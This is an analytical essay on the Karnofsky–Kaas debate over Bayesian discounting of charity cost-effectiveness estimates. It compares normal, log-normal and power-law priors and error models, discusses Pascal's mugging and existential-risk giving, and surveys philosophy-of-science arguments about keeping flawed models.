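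Kaas suggested a test of how small a probability people really give to astronomical waste. They imagine a magic coin that always lands heads if astronomical waste is real and preventable, and is otherwise fair. Anyone who would start to change their mind after dozens of heads in a row can't have started with a probability small enough to cancel the value of a vast future.

Each head doubles the odds, so about 72 heads in a row offset a factor of e⁻⁵⁰. For the tail probabilities in the table's second row, reaching even odds takes about 77 heads with the narrower log-normal prior and 22 with the wider one. "Dozens" is too vague because it covers both 24 heads and 72. A person who reaches even odds after 24 heads began at about one in 17 million, which a wide log-normal can accommodate, while a person who needs 72 began at about one in 5 × 10²¹. Most people would probably reach even odds well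 before 72 heads, though this is a guess about psychology that nobody in the discussion tested.

A person already has some evidence when the coin is tossed, so the coin test measures their present belief, which may be much less sceptical than their original prior. They should use that present belief to make decisions. But the test concerns a belief about the world, that a vast future exists to be lost, and Karnofsky denied that his prior concerned beliefs of that kind.

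### Karnofsky's replies in 2013

Karnofsky replied in two comments under *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* that he didn't find the Charity Doomsday Argument compelling. He wrote that someone can expect humanity to survive because they think the risk of extinction is low to begin with, or because they think it is high but doubt that a donation to one of today's charities is the only way to lower it. The risk might instead fall through the combined effect of many scattered actions, through projects that would find funding anyway, or through a charity in the far future.

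The first of these answers doesn't resolve the asteroid example, where the risk is already only one in a million per century and the expected gain is large because so much would be lost. The second answer is stronger, since Shulman's premise is about whole programmes and a donor has to choose where the next dollar goes. If a government would have paid for the tracking anyway, a donation achieves little. But the donor would have to be extremely sure of this. In the table's second row, even a 1 percent chance that the tracking would otherwise have gone unfunded leaves it 10⁸ times as good as aid.

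Karnofsky's main reply was that nothing he had written implied an extremely low probability for any particular event. His prior was over the merit of an action relative to other possible actions. Suppose action A has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and action B has a 50 percent chance of saving one. On paper, A is 2 × 10²⁰ times better. That figure could be wrong because A is less likely to work than it seems, B does more good than it seems, the estimate omits other consequences of either action, or it contains some other mistake. A person can therefore doubt that A is so much better than B without doubting that humanity might have a vast future.

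This is consistent with the scale he used in 2011, but it doesn't defend the normal curve against the vaccination example, which also compares actions. Whether it answers the Charity Doomsday Argument depends on what B does. If B saves only half a life, then denying that A is vastly better means denying either that the future is vast or that A can affect it. To match A, B would need its own chance, roughly 10⁻¹⁰, of saving those 10³⁰ lives.

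Karnofsky also expected that arguments nobody had yet thought of would mostly narrow such gaps. This is reasonable when someone has picked out an action because its estimate was extreme, but it doesn't establish how much the gap would narrow.

He also replied that a low probability is different from high confidence. He suggested imagining a huge number of simulated worlds that fit everything one has observed, and guessing the proportion in which a claim is true. A person could guess one in ten billion with very little confidence. He suspected that thinking in terms of bets leads people to confuse their dislike of risk with a belief that the probability can't be that low.

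The distinction is real, but it doesn't help much here, because a person who allows for the chance that their model is wrong no longer holds the tiny probability they began with. If low confidence means allowing a 1 percent chance that the right proportion is one in a thousand, the overall probability is at least one in 100,000 rather than one in ten billion.

To show that evidence can quickly raise a tiny probability, Karnofsky described someone who promises to generate a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰. Some number in that range must have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less. Yet if the person reports that this number came up, a listener will at once think it more likely than not that it did. Kaas had made a similar point about meeting an acquaintance in a foreign country. The odds against such a meeting may be billions to one, but a good look at the person's face is enough to overcome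 them.

Both examples show that a very small prior probability isn't a mistake in itself. But each number in Karnofsky's example is improbable only because there are so many others like it, one of which had to come up, whereas the 10⁻²³ in the table covers every value beyond ten standard deviations. The report of a number is very strong evidence because a false report would be very unlikely to name that exact number, but people often make false claims of enormous charitable value. In Karnofsky's model, a single rough estimate favours the estimated value over zero by only 1.65 to 1, so it could never change anyone's mind as quickly as the report does. In the same comments, Yudkowsky wrote that people who distrust strong evidence because experts are often overconfident should be equally suspicious of their own extreme priors.

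### Whether ordinary giving also shapes the future

Karnofsky thought that people who make arguments like Pascal's mugging neglect *flow-through effects*, the indirect and lasting consequences of doing good. A person whose life a charity saves goes on to help others, who help others in turn, and there may be a small chance that this eventually has an enormous effect. Karnofsky credited Beckstead with setting out the thinking behind this reply. Beckstead, speaking only for himself, had suggested two changes to the prior.

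One option was to define the prior over the *expected* good of an action, using the probabilities a careful person would have assigned on the evidence available at the time. Past successes then count against a narrow prior only if someone could have foreseen them. Beckstead compared this to the stock market, where the enormous rise of some shares doesn't show that anyone could have known they were cheap. This weakens the Green Revolution example, since donors who fund research can't know the results in advance. It does little to weaken the vaccination example, because trials had measured the benefit before later donors gave. It doesn't affect the asteroid tracking example, because Kaas's figures were already expected values.

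The other change was to count all of an action's indirect effects as part of the good it does. If humanity has a decent chance of a vast future and ordinary actions can influence that future, work aimed directly at existential risk needn't be many orders of magnitude better than everything else. A vast future then no longer implies a huge gap between charities, so Beckstead thought the Charity Doomsday Argument would fail.

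Kaas tried to estimate one such effect, the possibility that saving lives speeds up economic growth and so brings forward the settlement of space. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, each year of delay puts about one of the 6.3 billion reachable galaxies out of reach. At half the speed of light, 120 million galaxies are reachable and one is lost every fifty years, which is almost the same proportion per year. Kaas then supposed that a poor country of 100 million people changes the date of settlement by one month. That is about 0.026 seconds per person, equivalent to roughly 10⁻¹⁹ of the future. On these figures, $10,000 spent on tracking asteroids protects about 75 million times as much of the future as $10,000 spent on aid.

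Kaas also considered a donor who cares only about people alive now. About 1.8 people die every second, so if settling space sooner somehow brought technology that prevented those deaths, saving one life would indirectly save a small fraction of another. He put the fraction at a fortieth, though his inputs give about a twentieth. Either way, the direct benefit is much larger.

Bostrom had likewise put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically change when settlement begins by only years or decades, so he reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Karnofsky saw no reason to think that cutting the risk by a percentage point was easier than bringing settlement forward by 10 million years, and he suspected that "a single percentage point" only sounded small. He was right that Bostrom's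 comparison leaves out how hard each task is. But if settlement would otherwise begin within the next few thousand years, nobody can bring it forward by 10 million, whereas cutting the risk by a point is at least possible.

Karnofsky's other, more important objection was that faster development also makes extinction less likely. If so, a calculation based on timing alone misses the main effect. Since $10,000 of tracking protects 10⁻¹⁰ of the future and the same sum spent on aid saves ten lives, the two are equal if each life saved improves humanity's chances by just 10⁻¹¹. If humanity's survival depended entirely on the people alive today, and all ten billion had equal influence, each would account for 10⁻¹⁰, ten times the amount needed. But this influence could be good or bad. Kaas noted that growth might make societies more stable, or might produce dangerous technologies faster than people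 can learn to handle them. Nobody in the exchange estimated the net effect or showed that it was positive.

Kaas objected that it would be a major coincidence if saving lives in poor countries turned out to be the best way to make humanity safer. That is a fair objection to the claim that aid is the best option, but Beckstead's argument requires only that aid comes within a few orders of magnitude of the best option. Beckstead suspected that global health wasn't the best way to shape the far future, though he didn't find this totally obvious. Kaas accepted that with indirect effects included, the gaps were "no longer astronomical in size". He still guessed that direct work on existential risk was better, since so few people were doing it and much of what they did was badly thought through, but he called this argument vague and sketchy.

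Flow-through effects could therefore reconcile a log-normal prior with a vast future, if they are positive and large enough. They would raise the value of aid without giving any reason to doubt the value of tracking asteroids. The estimate for tracking would then be much closer to the middle of the prior, so a Bayesian adjustment would reduce it much less.

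## Do more realistic priors lead to different conclusions?

Karnofsky expected his broad conclusions to hold under a more realistic prior. His model makes two separate assumptions, one about the prior's shape and one about how an estimate's error grows with its size. His critics mostly attacked the prior, but the result that a larger claim can count for less than a smaller one depends mainly on the assumption about error.

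### Karnofsky's criterion

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* gives the example of a charity that hopes to invent "metawidgets". A donor sees a 49.99 percent chance that the money achieves nothing, a 50 percent chance of a return of 1, and a 0.01 percent chance of a return of 100. The expected return is 0.51, of which the extreme outcome contributes only 0.01. The donor then orders an analysis that is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random. It gives an answer of 100. That answer is four times as likely if the true return is 100 as if it is anything else, so the extreme outcome now contributes 0.04 and the expected return rises to 0.54. Although the analysis is good evidence of a return of 100, the donor should hardly change the estimate.

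Suppose that the best possible return is 10,000 and that the analysis reports it. If this return is 100 times less likely than the old one, it still contributes 0.04 to the expected return. It contributes 0.4 if it is only ten times less likely, and 0.004 if it is 1,000 times less likely. These cases illustrate the criterion that Karnofsky gave Noble in 2011, which is whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. The probability does fall faster in a power law whenever the tail exponent α is above 1, and it always does far enough into the tail of a normal or log-normal distribution.

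### Errors as large as the estimate

In the second post on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky gave a reason, based mostly on a conversation with Amodei, to expect the same result from other distributions. He assumed that the chance of a rough estimate's true value being zero or less stays the same as the estimate grows. The estimate's curve then widens until it is almost level over the range where the prior puts most of its probability. Because the curve is about equally high across that range, the posterior moves back toward the prior.

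A power-law prior puts this to the test. Let the true value v be at least 1, let the probability of exceeding v be v^(−α), and keep Karnofsky's normal error with a standard deviation of X. Then

posterior(v) ∝ v^(−α−1) × exp(−(X − v)²/2X²)

The exponential lies between 0.6 and 1 for v from 0 to 2X, so the posterior has nearly the same shape as the prior until v is well above X. Values around X have a probability of roughly X^(−α), so they add about X · X^(−α) = X^(1−α) to the posterior mean. This amount shrinks as the claim grows if α is above 1 and increases if α is below 1.

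The top half of the table gives the posterior means under this assumption. The bottom half assumes instead that every estimate has a typical error of a factor of ten, whatever its size. Values are multiples of the smallest possible value for the power laws and of the median for the log-normal. The log-normal's standard deviation is also a factor of ten.

| Estimate error | Prior | Estimate of 100 | Estimate of 10,000 | Estimate of 1,000,000 |
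|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the estimate | Log-normal | 9.6 | 15 | 14 |
| As large as the estimate | Power law, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| As large as the estimate | Power law, α = 1.11 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| As large as the estimate | Power law, α = 0.5 | 19 | 210 | 2,100 |
| A factor of ten | Log-normal | 38 | 380 | 3,800 |
| A factor of ten | Power law, α = 1.5 | 5.5 | 70 | 5,000 |
| A factor of ten | Power law, α = 1.11 | 13 | 430 | 39,000 |
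| A factor of ten | Power law, α = 0.5 | 125 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the top half, Karnofsky's criterion works as he expected. If α is above 1, the posterior mean approaches the prior mean, which is 3 when α is 1.5 and about 10 when α is 1.11. No claim can push it far beyond that. If α is 0.5, the posterior mean grows with the square root of the claim, so the mugger can always win by naming a bigger number.

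The decline in the posterior mean at large estimates is less robust. With an exponent α of 1.5, the posterior mean peaks at 3.04, for an estimate of about 300, and then declines by roughly 1 percent. With an α of 1.11, it always rises slightly as the estimate grows. The decline appears only when α is above about 1.4.

Karnofsky handled a log-normal prior by running the same analysis on the logarithm of the good done. In September 2011, Guy Srinivasan, a reader of GiveWell's blog, noticed that Amodei's paper gave the log of the error a mean of 0 and the error itself a mean of 1. These can't both be true, because a mean log of 0 makes the median error 1, and the mean of a log-normal distribution is higher than its median. Someone replied that "mean" must have been a slip for "median". Donors who maximise expected value need the mean, and Kaas argued that using the median biases the result downwards.

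In the logarithmic version, a claim of 100 could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and a claim of a million by a factor of a million. With the table's log-normal prior, the posterior median peaks at 3.2, for an estimate of 10, and then falls back towards 1. The posterior mean peaks at about 22, for an estimate of about 475, and then falls only to 14. Srinivasan redid the calculation in a spreadsheet, using errors with a mean of 1, and concluded that Karnofsky's point still held qualitatively. It does, but the penalty for a larger claim is now mild.

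### Errors of a constant factor

Karnofsky's first post said the typical rough estimate "involves geometrically combining multiple unreliable figures". Errors in such a calculation multiply. If an analyst multiplies five independent guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7, whether it is ten or ten million. This is a reason to model the typical error as the same factor for estimates of any size.

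Let θ be the logarithm of the true value, y the logarithm of the estimate x, and s the standard deviation of the log error. The power-law prior becomes exp(−αθ), and multiplying it by a bell-shaped likelihood gives another bell curve:

exp(−αθ) × exp(−(y − θ)²/2s²) ∝ exp(−(θ − (y − αs²))²/2s²)

The prior has moved the centre down by αs² and left the width alone. To get from the centre of the log curve to the mean of the value itself, one multiplies by exp(s²/2), so

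posterior mean = x × exp(−(α − ½)s²)

The discount doesn't depend on x. For an exponent of 1.5 and an error of a factor of ten (s = 2.3), it is about 1/200 whether the estimate is a million or a trillion. The formula ignores the prior's lower limit of 1, which matters for small estimates. The table accounts for this limit, so an estimate of 100 shrinks only to 5.5.

With a log-normal prior of standard deviation σ on the log scale and a median of 1, the logarithm shrinks in proportion:

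posterior mean = x^w × exp(ws²/2), where w = σ²/(σ² + s²)

If the prior and the error are equally wide, w is one half, and a hundredfold increase in the estimate raises the posterior mean only tenfold. Higher estimates are therefore discounted more, but they still rank above lower ones.

If the error is a constant factor, no prior over positive values can make the posterior mean fall as the estimate rises. For any two possible true values a and b, with b the larger, doubling the estimate multiplies the odds of b over a by (b/a)^(0.69/s²), which is always more than 1. The prior affects only how much the posterior mean rises.

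Karnofsky had asked for a rival model. When he reposted the second essay from GiveWell's blog to LessWrong, he gave an example of the kind of conclusion it would have to support, that a higher rough estimate necessarily means a higher posterior. The constant-factor model supports that conclusion and is no more complicated than his own. One LessWrong reader had already identified the weak point, writing that the prior is meant to account for suspicion of high estimates and asking why that suspicion should be added again by inflating the error.

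But much of what Karnofsky wanted from the model still holds. A cut to 1/200 is severe, and the cut grows quickly as estimates become less reliable. If the typical error is a factor of 100 instead of ten, s² is four times as large and the estimate is cut to 1/1,600,000,000. A donor comparing a careful estimate with a wild one should still strongly prefer the careful one unless the wild one is enormously higher.

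The size of the discount also depends on what "unbiased" means. The formula assumes that an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Because overestimates by a factor of ten add more than underestimates by a factor of ten subtract, such estimates are too high on average, by a factor of 14 when the typical error is a factor of ten. If estimates are instead right on average, the discount is exp(−(α − 1)s²). With the same typical error, it is only 1/14 for an exponent of 1.5, and it disappears for an exponent of 1, so a donor could take the estimate literally. Karnofsky's threshold of 1 therefore also appears in a model he didn't use. But estimates that are right on average in this way would be odd, because most would be far too low, offset by a few enormous overestimates, and people who promote a cause seldom produce figures that are usually too low.

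### How common are wild overestimates?

The two error models differ in how often estimates are far too high. In Karnofsky's model, a charity worth almost nothing can receive an estimate of a million about as easily as an estimate of 100. In the other, the typical error is always a factor of ten, so about 2 percent of estimates are at least 100 times too high, but only about one in a billion is at least a million times too high.

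Many real cases fall between these. Suppose that exaggerating ten times as much is 10^β times rarer. With a power-law prior, true values near the claim then add about X^(1+β−α) to the posterior mean, provided β is less than α. This contribution shrinks as the claim grows only if α is more than 1 + β. Karnofsky's criterion is the special case in which β is 0, meaning that the wildest exaggerations are as common as moderate ones. If α is 1.5, the contribution shrinks only if exaggerations by a factor of 1,000 are at least a third as common as exaggerations by a factor of 100. If α is 1.11, they must be at least 78 percent as common.

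A stranger in the street can name a huge number as easily as a small one, so β is close to 0 for Pascal's mugging, and Karnofsky's assumption suits it well. The assumption suits the asteroid estimate much less well, because an analyst would have to badly misread the record of impacts, the programme's budget or the size of the world's population to be wrong by a factor of a million about the lives at stake today. Claims about the whole future are harder to check, and wild errors in them are presumably more common.

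In 1973 Philip Dawid worked out what happens to a posterior as an observation moves further from the prior, and Anthony O'Hagan and Luis Pericchi reviewed the later work in 2012. The posterior generally follows the source with the lighter tail, because large deviations are less surprising in the source with the heavier one. If real differences between charities have a heavy tail and errors a thin one, a donor should believe an extreme estimate. With a power-law prior of exponent 1.5, an estimate of 10 with a normal error of 1 has a posterior mean of about 9.7. The normal prior in Karnofsky's chart cuts the same estimate to 5, halfway to the prior mean, because neither tail is heavier. If the errors have the heavier tail, the posterior returns to the prior as the estimate becomes more extreme.

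So a donor who knows only that charities' cost-effectiveness follows a power law doesn't yet know how to treat a large estimate, because that also depends on how much rarer large errors are than small ones. By November 2011 GiveWell had reported serious errors in a leading reference work that estimates the cost-effectiveness of aid programmes, but finding particular errors doesn't show how often errors of each size occur.

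Kaas tried to avoid choosing a distribution by treating an existential-risk project as an all-or-nothing bet, in which the true value is either the estimate, E, or zero, and the donor gives E some probability p. A LessWrong reader had described a similar case, in which a charity that says it has invented a safe HIV vaccine costing $20 a dose is probably either lying, mistaken or extraordinarily effective, and a project of middling value is much less likely. The bet's expected value is pE, so a tenfold larger claim is worth less only if it is more than ten times less likely to be true.

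Kaas used Anna Salamon's calculation that research on the risks of advanced AI would save about eight existing lives per dollar. Aid that saves a life for $1,000 is roughly 10,000 times less effective. Even counting only people alive now, a donor would have to give Salamon's figure less than a one-in-10,000 chance of being right to prefer aid. Kaas guessed that the figure was too high, but not by a factor of 10,000. He also argued that the calculation itself counts as evidence, because most charities achieve little, but few of those publish plausible calculations showing enormous effects.

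That last argument is sound only if plausible-looking calculations are much rarer for projects that don't work than for projects that do. This may not be true when a project's supporters are practised at making such calculations. In the all-or-nothing model, p has to represent everything the donor doesn't know, and Kaas's example shows how small p would need to be but doesn't establish its actual value.

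### Whether the discount is large enough

Even when α is above 1, the discount may be too small to change a donor's choice. Kaas illustrated this with a power-law prior for the number of lives a charity saves per million dollars, with a minimum of 10 and an exponent of 1.5. Under this prior, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives, which is the number he assumed was claimed for international aid. One in a million saves at least 100,000, the number he assumed was claimed for existential-risk work.

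He gave several reasons why finding the best charity in a million is less daunting than it sounds. Most of the million are obviously poor candidates, and donors can rule them out just by knowing what they work on. If donors can already find the best charity in 1,000, they might manage a useful guess at the best of 1,000 such charities. They also wouldn't have to identify the best one, since a shortlist of 100 would be "more than sufficient". This last point is too generous, because if one charity on the list saves 100,000 lives and the other 99 achieve little, a random pick saves about 1,000 on average, which only matches aid.

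His more general point is right. Under this prior, existential-risk returns are 100 times as large but 1,000 times as rare, so evidence that favours them by more than ten to one is enough to put them ahead. If the exponent α were 1.11, evidence that favours them by less than two to one would be enough. The evidence needed approaches zero as α approaches 1.

Under the constant-factor formula, the conclusion depends heavily on how reliable the estimates are. If the estimate of 1,000 lives for aid is typically wrong by a factor of 2, its posterior mean is about 620 lives. The estimate of 100,000 for existential-risk work has a posterior mean of 7,500 if it is typically wrong by a factor of 5, about 700 if by a factor of 10, and about 96 if by a factor of 30. A donor could therefore accept Kaas's prior and reasonably choose either cause, depending on whether they think the existential-risk estimate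 is typically wrong by a factor of 5 or 30. Neither Karnofsky nor Kaas tried to measure that error.

All of these power laws assume that a project does at least some good. But one commenter told Kaas that work on a dangerous technology might make the danger worse, especially if the people making the mistake are capable and dedicated. Shulman had suggested modeling this possibility with the product of two quantities. The first represents whether the project helps or harms, and follows a normal curve with much of its probability below zero. The second represents the scale on which the project operates, and is always positive with a heavy tail.

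If a project's scale and the sign of its effect (+1 for help, −1 for harm) are independent, its expected value is the average scale times the average sign. A project with a 55 percent chance of helping and a 45 percent chance of doing equal harm is worth a tenth of its scale. Evidence of a larger scale increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm, and it raises the expected value in proportion. Doubt about the sign cancels a ten-billion-fold advantage in scale only if the chances of help and harm are equal to within about one part in ten billion. But if the expected sign is negative, a larger scale makes the project worse, and a prior limited to positive values cannot represent this.

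### Choosing between log-normal and power-law priors

Michael Dickens faced this choice in 2016, when he built a spreadsheet for comparing charities. He roughly estimated that existential-risk work was 10⁴⁰ times as valuable as giving cash to poor households through GiveDirectly, with a typical error of a factor of 100. A power-law prior with an exponent of 1.5 reduced this to about 6 × 10³⁰, which matches the formula above. A log-normal prior with a standard deviation of about a factor of 3 reduced it to 225. The width of the log-normal also mattered a great deal, since widening the standard deviation to a factor of 32 raised the result to 2.5 × 10¹⁴.

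Dickens's log-normal results are posterior medians, while his power-law results are means. For the narrow log-normal, the mean is about 420 and the median is 225, but this difference hardly matters compared with a gap of 28 orders of magnitude.

He weakly preferred the log-normal. When an action's effects multiply over many steps, the result tends towards a log-normal distribution, and he found this a plausible picture of how charities do good. He also couldn't believe that giving $1 to AI safety did as much good as giving $94 quadrillion to GiveDirectly, which is the figure the formula gives for a power law with an exponent of 3. That exponent implies a much thinner tail than anyone else in the debate proposed for a power law. He then chose the narrow width because it gave reasonable-looking answers, and acknowledged that this came close to assuming the conclusion.

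Dickens defended his approach by arguing that people have good intuitions about some comparisons, such as cash against mosquito nets, and can use them to set a prior for comparisons where they have none. Kaas had objected to this kind of reasoning in 2013, arguing that a probability has to come from a model of the world and that a donor can't choose one on the grounds that it leads to sensible decisions. Dickens's narrow prior also has the same fault as Karnofsky's. It places a charity 10,000 times better than the median eight standard deviations out, which gives it a probability below one in a quadrillion.

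Nine years later, Dickens looked for evidence in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* (2025), using the estimated cost-effectiveness of 93 health programmes from the third edition of *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work on health spending. A power law with an exponent of 1.11 fitted the estimates well. In a standard test of fit, 79 percent of random samples from that power law would match it less closely than the real data did. A normal distribution clearly failed the same test, but a log-normal passed at 96 percent, so the title overstates the result, as a commenter pointed out. The power law and the log-normal differ mainly in the far tail, where a sample of 93 programmes has few cases.

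The exponent is also uncertain, because errors in the estimates spread them out and make the tail look heavier than it is. Dickens simulated this and found that the true exponent would be about 1.15 if the estimates are typically off by 50 percent, and about 1.8 if they are typically off by 100 percent. For an estimate with a factor-of-ten error, the constant-factor discount is 1/25 with an exponent of 1.11 and about 1/1,000 with an exponent of 1.8.

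Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. When Dickens repeatedly drew 93 programmes from a power law with a true exponent of 1.1, the fitted exponents had a standard deviation of 0.27, so values below 1 would be common. A donor can't tell from the best available data on health programmes which side of Karnofsky's threshold the real distribution lies on. It is also uncertain whether existential-risk work belongs to the same distribution.

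### The cost of a slowly falling tail

Karnofsky predicted that any prior failing his criterion would have strange implications. If α is 1 or less, the average value of an action is infinite before any evidence comes in. Limiting how much good an action can do makes the average finite. If no action can be worth more than 10³⁰ times as much as the least valuable one, then with α at 1 the average is only 69 times the smallest value, which is strange but manageable. With α at 0.8, the average is four million times the smallest value, and nearly all of it comes from actions close to the limit, so a donor with that prior would care about little except whether the limit is right.

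Priors based on simplicity are worse. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal of learning from evidence, gives each possible world a probability that halves with every extra bit in a program that generates it. Very short programs can generate some enormous numbers, such as 3^^^3, a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. If a 1,000-bit program can describe a world with 3^^^3 people, that world gets a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and multiplying this by 3^^^3 still gives an incomprehensibly large number. Yudkowsky pointed out that the expected value of an action then does not converge, because the size of the possible worlds grows far faster than the length of their programs.

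Kaas listed several ways to refuse the mugger, some of which leave the prior unchanged. One is to cap how much any outcome can matter. For instance, if n good lives are worth 1 − 1/n², ten lives for certain are worth 0.99, and a 90 percent chance of 3^^^3 lives is worth at most 0.9. The mugger can no longer win by naming a bigger number. But a person with these values would let almost any number of people die to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing everyone, which one commenter found plainly wrong. Shulman replied to similar complaints that a capped scale of value can take many forms and can give extra weight to large numbers. Any such cap gives up the simple adding of benefits that Karnofsky and his critics had both assumed.

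The economist Robin Hanson proposed changing the prior instead. If one person decides the fate of N others, only one of those N + 1 people has such influence. Someone who doesn't yet know which of them they are should therefore assign a probability of about 1/N to being the one who decides. This penalty grows in proportion to the number of lives claimed, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. In the terms used above, Hanson's argument gives a tail exponent of 1, which is exactly Karnofsky's threshold. Kaas reached a similar limit by supposing that people decisively affect one life each on average, which means that at most one person in N can decisively affect N lives.

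This justification is better than Dickens's appeal to reasonable answers because it rests on a fact about how influence must be distributed. But a commenter pointed out an odd consequence. Bystanders who overhear the mugger have no influence over the N people, so they seem to escape the penalty and could believe what the mugger's target can't, on the same evidence. The usual reply is that the penalty should also apply to being anywhere near such an influential person, since that is nearly as rare. Hanson thought the penalty seemed to deal with the basic problem, but he expected people to find new cases that would undermine it.

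Yudkowsky raised a more serious difficulty in *Pascal’s Muggle* (2013). The mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) for $5. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* quotes the scene, in which the other person puts the chance of having so great an effect at about one in a googolplex and refuses. The mugger then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. Someone who held that prior should still believe the offer is bogus, because overcoming odds of one in a googolplex takes about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. If human senses take in a few million bits a second, collecting that much would take more than 10⁹³ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. A physicist with the same prior would have to reject any theory that gave people this much influence, however well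 experiments supported it.

The problem is much less severe for smaller numbers. A penalty of one in 10²¹ takes only about 70 bits of evidence to overcome, and ordinary evidence can supply that. Even in the mugger's case, a person could sensibly hand over the $5 while remaining all but certain that the offer was false. Suppose the silhouette is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if he isn't. The chance that he is honest is still only about a billion in a googolplex, but with a googolplex of lives at stake, the expected value of the offer is about a billion lives. Under Hanson's penalty, the value of paying therefore depends on the strength of the evidence instead of the size of the claim.

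## Is the absence of a better model a good reason to keep a flawed one?

Karnofsky's remark that nobody had proposed a better model could support his prior in three ways:

1. The lack of rivals is evidence for the model. If capable people have looked for an alternative and failed, there may not be one.
2. People have to use some model in the meantime, and a flawed one may be better than nothing.
3. The conclusion would survive any improvement to the model, so the flaws don't matter.

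Karnofsky relied mainly on the claim that his conclusion would survive a better model. He never said that the bell curve was true, and he trusted his intuitions more than the framework, so he didn't need a model to decide where to give. The rival model he asked for also had to lead to different broad conclusions, so one that fitted the facts better but gave the same advice wouldn't have counted. He expected more sophisticated models to give the same advice. One of his readers objected that a model which reaches the right conclusions without describing reality should be replaced rather than refined. That is too strict, because scientists often get good results from false models.

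### False models that work

The statistician George Box, who said that all models are wrong but some are useful, gave the ideal gas law as an example in 1979. The law treats the molecules of a gas as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is exactly like that, but the law works well for air at everyday pressures and poorly for a gas that is close to turning into liquid. Box saw no point in asking whether such a model was true, but he wanted scientists to look for its important faults. He compared worrying about trivial ones to worrying about mice when there are tigers around.

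In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. The formula for a falling body assumes a vacuum, yet it works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof. It works badly for a feather, and Friedman thought specifying where a formula applies was an important part of the work. He also considered complaints about unrealistic assumptions mostly irrelevant unless the critic could show that a different theory predicted better over an equally wide range, which is nearly what Karnofsky asked of his own critics.

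But Friedman's standard requires a record of successful predictions, and Karnofsky's prior had none. To build such a record, somebody would have had to compare the results of donors who adjusted estimates this way with those of donors who didn't. Shulman's point about vaccination also met the standard, since he objected to a false prediction.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in 1962 that scientists drop an established theory only when they have another to replace it, because without one they couldn't continue doing research. For about sixty years, astronomers' calculations from Newton's theory gave only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to Earth. They kept the theory, and in about 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the calculations were wrong. The philosopher Imre Lakatos held in 1970 that an anomaly alone never overthrows a theory.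 He argued that a rival has to explain what the old theory explained and also correctly predict something new.

This patience with Newton's theory was justified because the theory had already accounted for the planets and the tides. The simplified prior had no comparable successes, and there was arguably a better alternative from the start, the log-normal curve that Karnofsky soon fell back on.

### Can a failed search count as evidence?

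In *The No Alternatives Argument*, the philosophers Richard Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that a failure to find rivals can make a hypothesis more probable. They were thinking of fields such as string theory, where physicists can't yet carry out the decisive experiments.

Let T be the claim that a hypothesis is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Let F be the fact that scientists have searched for an alternative and found none. The connection between them runs through Y, the number of alternatives that satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the same data and make distinguishable predictions. A search can also fail because the problem is hard or the searchers lack skill or resources, so a further variable, D, stands for difficulty. The proof makes five assumptions:

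- Once someone knows Y, learning F gives them no further information about T.
- Y and D are independent.
- A search is at least as likely to fail when there are fewer alternatives, and at least as likely to fail when the problem is harder.
- The hypothesis is at least as likely to be adequate when there are fewer alternatives.
- Nobody is certain of Y in advance, and for at least one pair of possible values, the smaller number makes both a failed search and an adequate hypothesis strictly more likely.

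Write yᵢ for the probability of i alternatives and dⱼ for the probability of difficulty j. Let tᵢ be the probability of T given i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ the probability of F given i alternatives and difficulty j. Then

P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

where the sum runs over all values of i, j and k. If k is larger than i, neither bracket can be negative. If k is smaller, neither can be positive. The product is therefore never negative, and the last assumption makes at least one product positive, so F raises the probability of T.

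A failed search for alternatives raises the probability that a hypothesis is adequate by more when the search was likely to find any that existed. Suppose there are either no alternatives or nine, with equal probability, and the hypothesis has a 90 percent chance of being adequate if there are none and a 10 percent chance if there are nine. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are nine alternatives, a long search misses them all 10 percent of the time on an easy problem and 90 percent of the time on a hard one. When the search finds none, the probability that the hypothesis is adequate rises from 50 to 63 percent, but so does the probability that the problem is hard. If a brief search would miss all nine 90 percent of the time on an easy problem and always on a hard one, finding none raises the probability of adequacy only to 51 percent.

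Dawid and colleagues accept that a failed search may be better evidence of a hard problem than of a sound hypothesis. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singled out the assumption that Y and D are independent and proved a more general version of the theorem. Van Basshuysen (2015) argued, in *Dawid et al.’s (2015) no alternatives argument*, that the proof begs the question because it can persuade only people who already accept that indirect evidence of this kind can confirm a theory. Tushar Menon argued that the increase is significant only with implausible prior probabilities for Y. Dawid replied, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, that suitable priors are plausible in a successful research field.

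Even if the theorem is beyond dispute, it gives Karnofsky's prior little support. A hypothesis that conflicts with past observations isn't empirically adequate, however many searches for an alternative fail, so the normal curve is ruled out. The theorem could better support the log-normal curve, but the search for rivals had lasted four months, mostly in blog comments. Physicists' confidence in the Higgs mechanism, an example from Dawid and colleagues, came after decades of work by a large profession with a long record of correct predictions. Research on how much good charities do had no such record.

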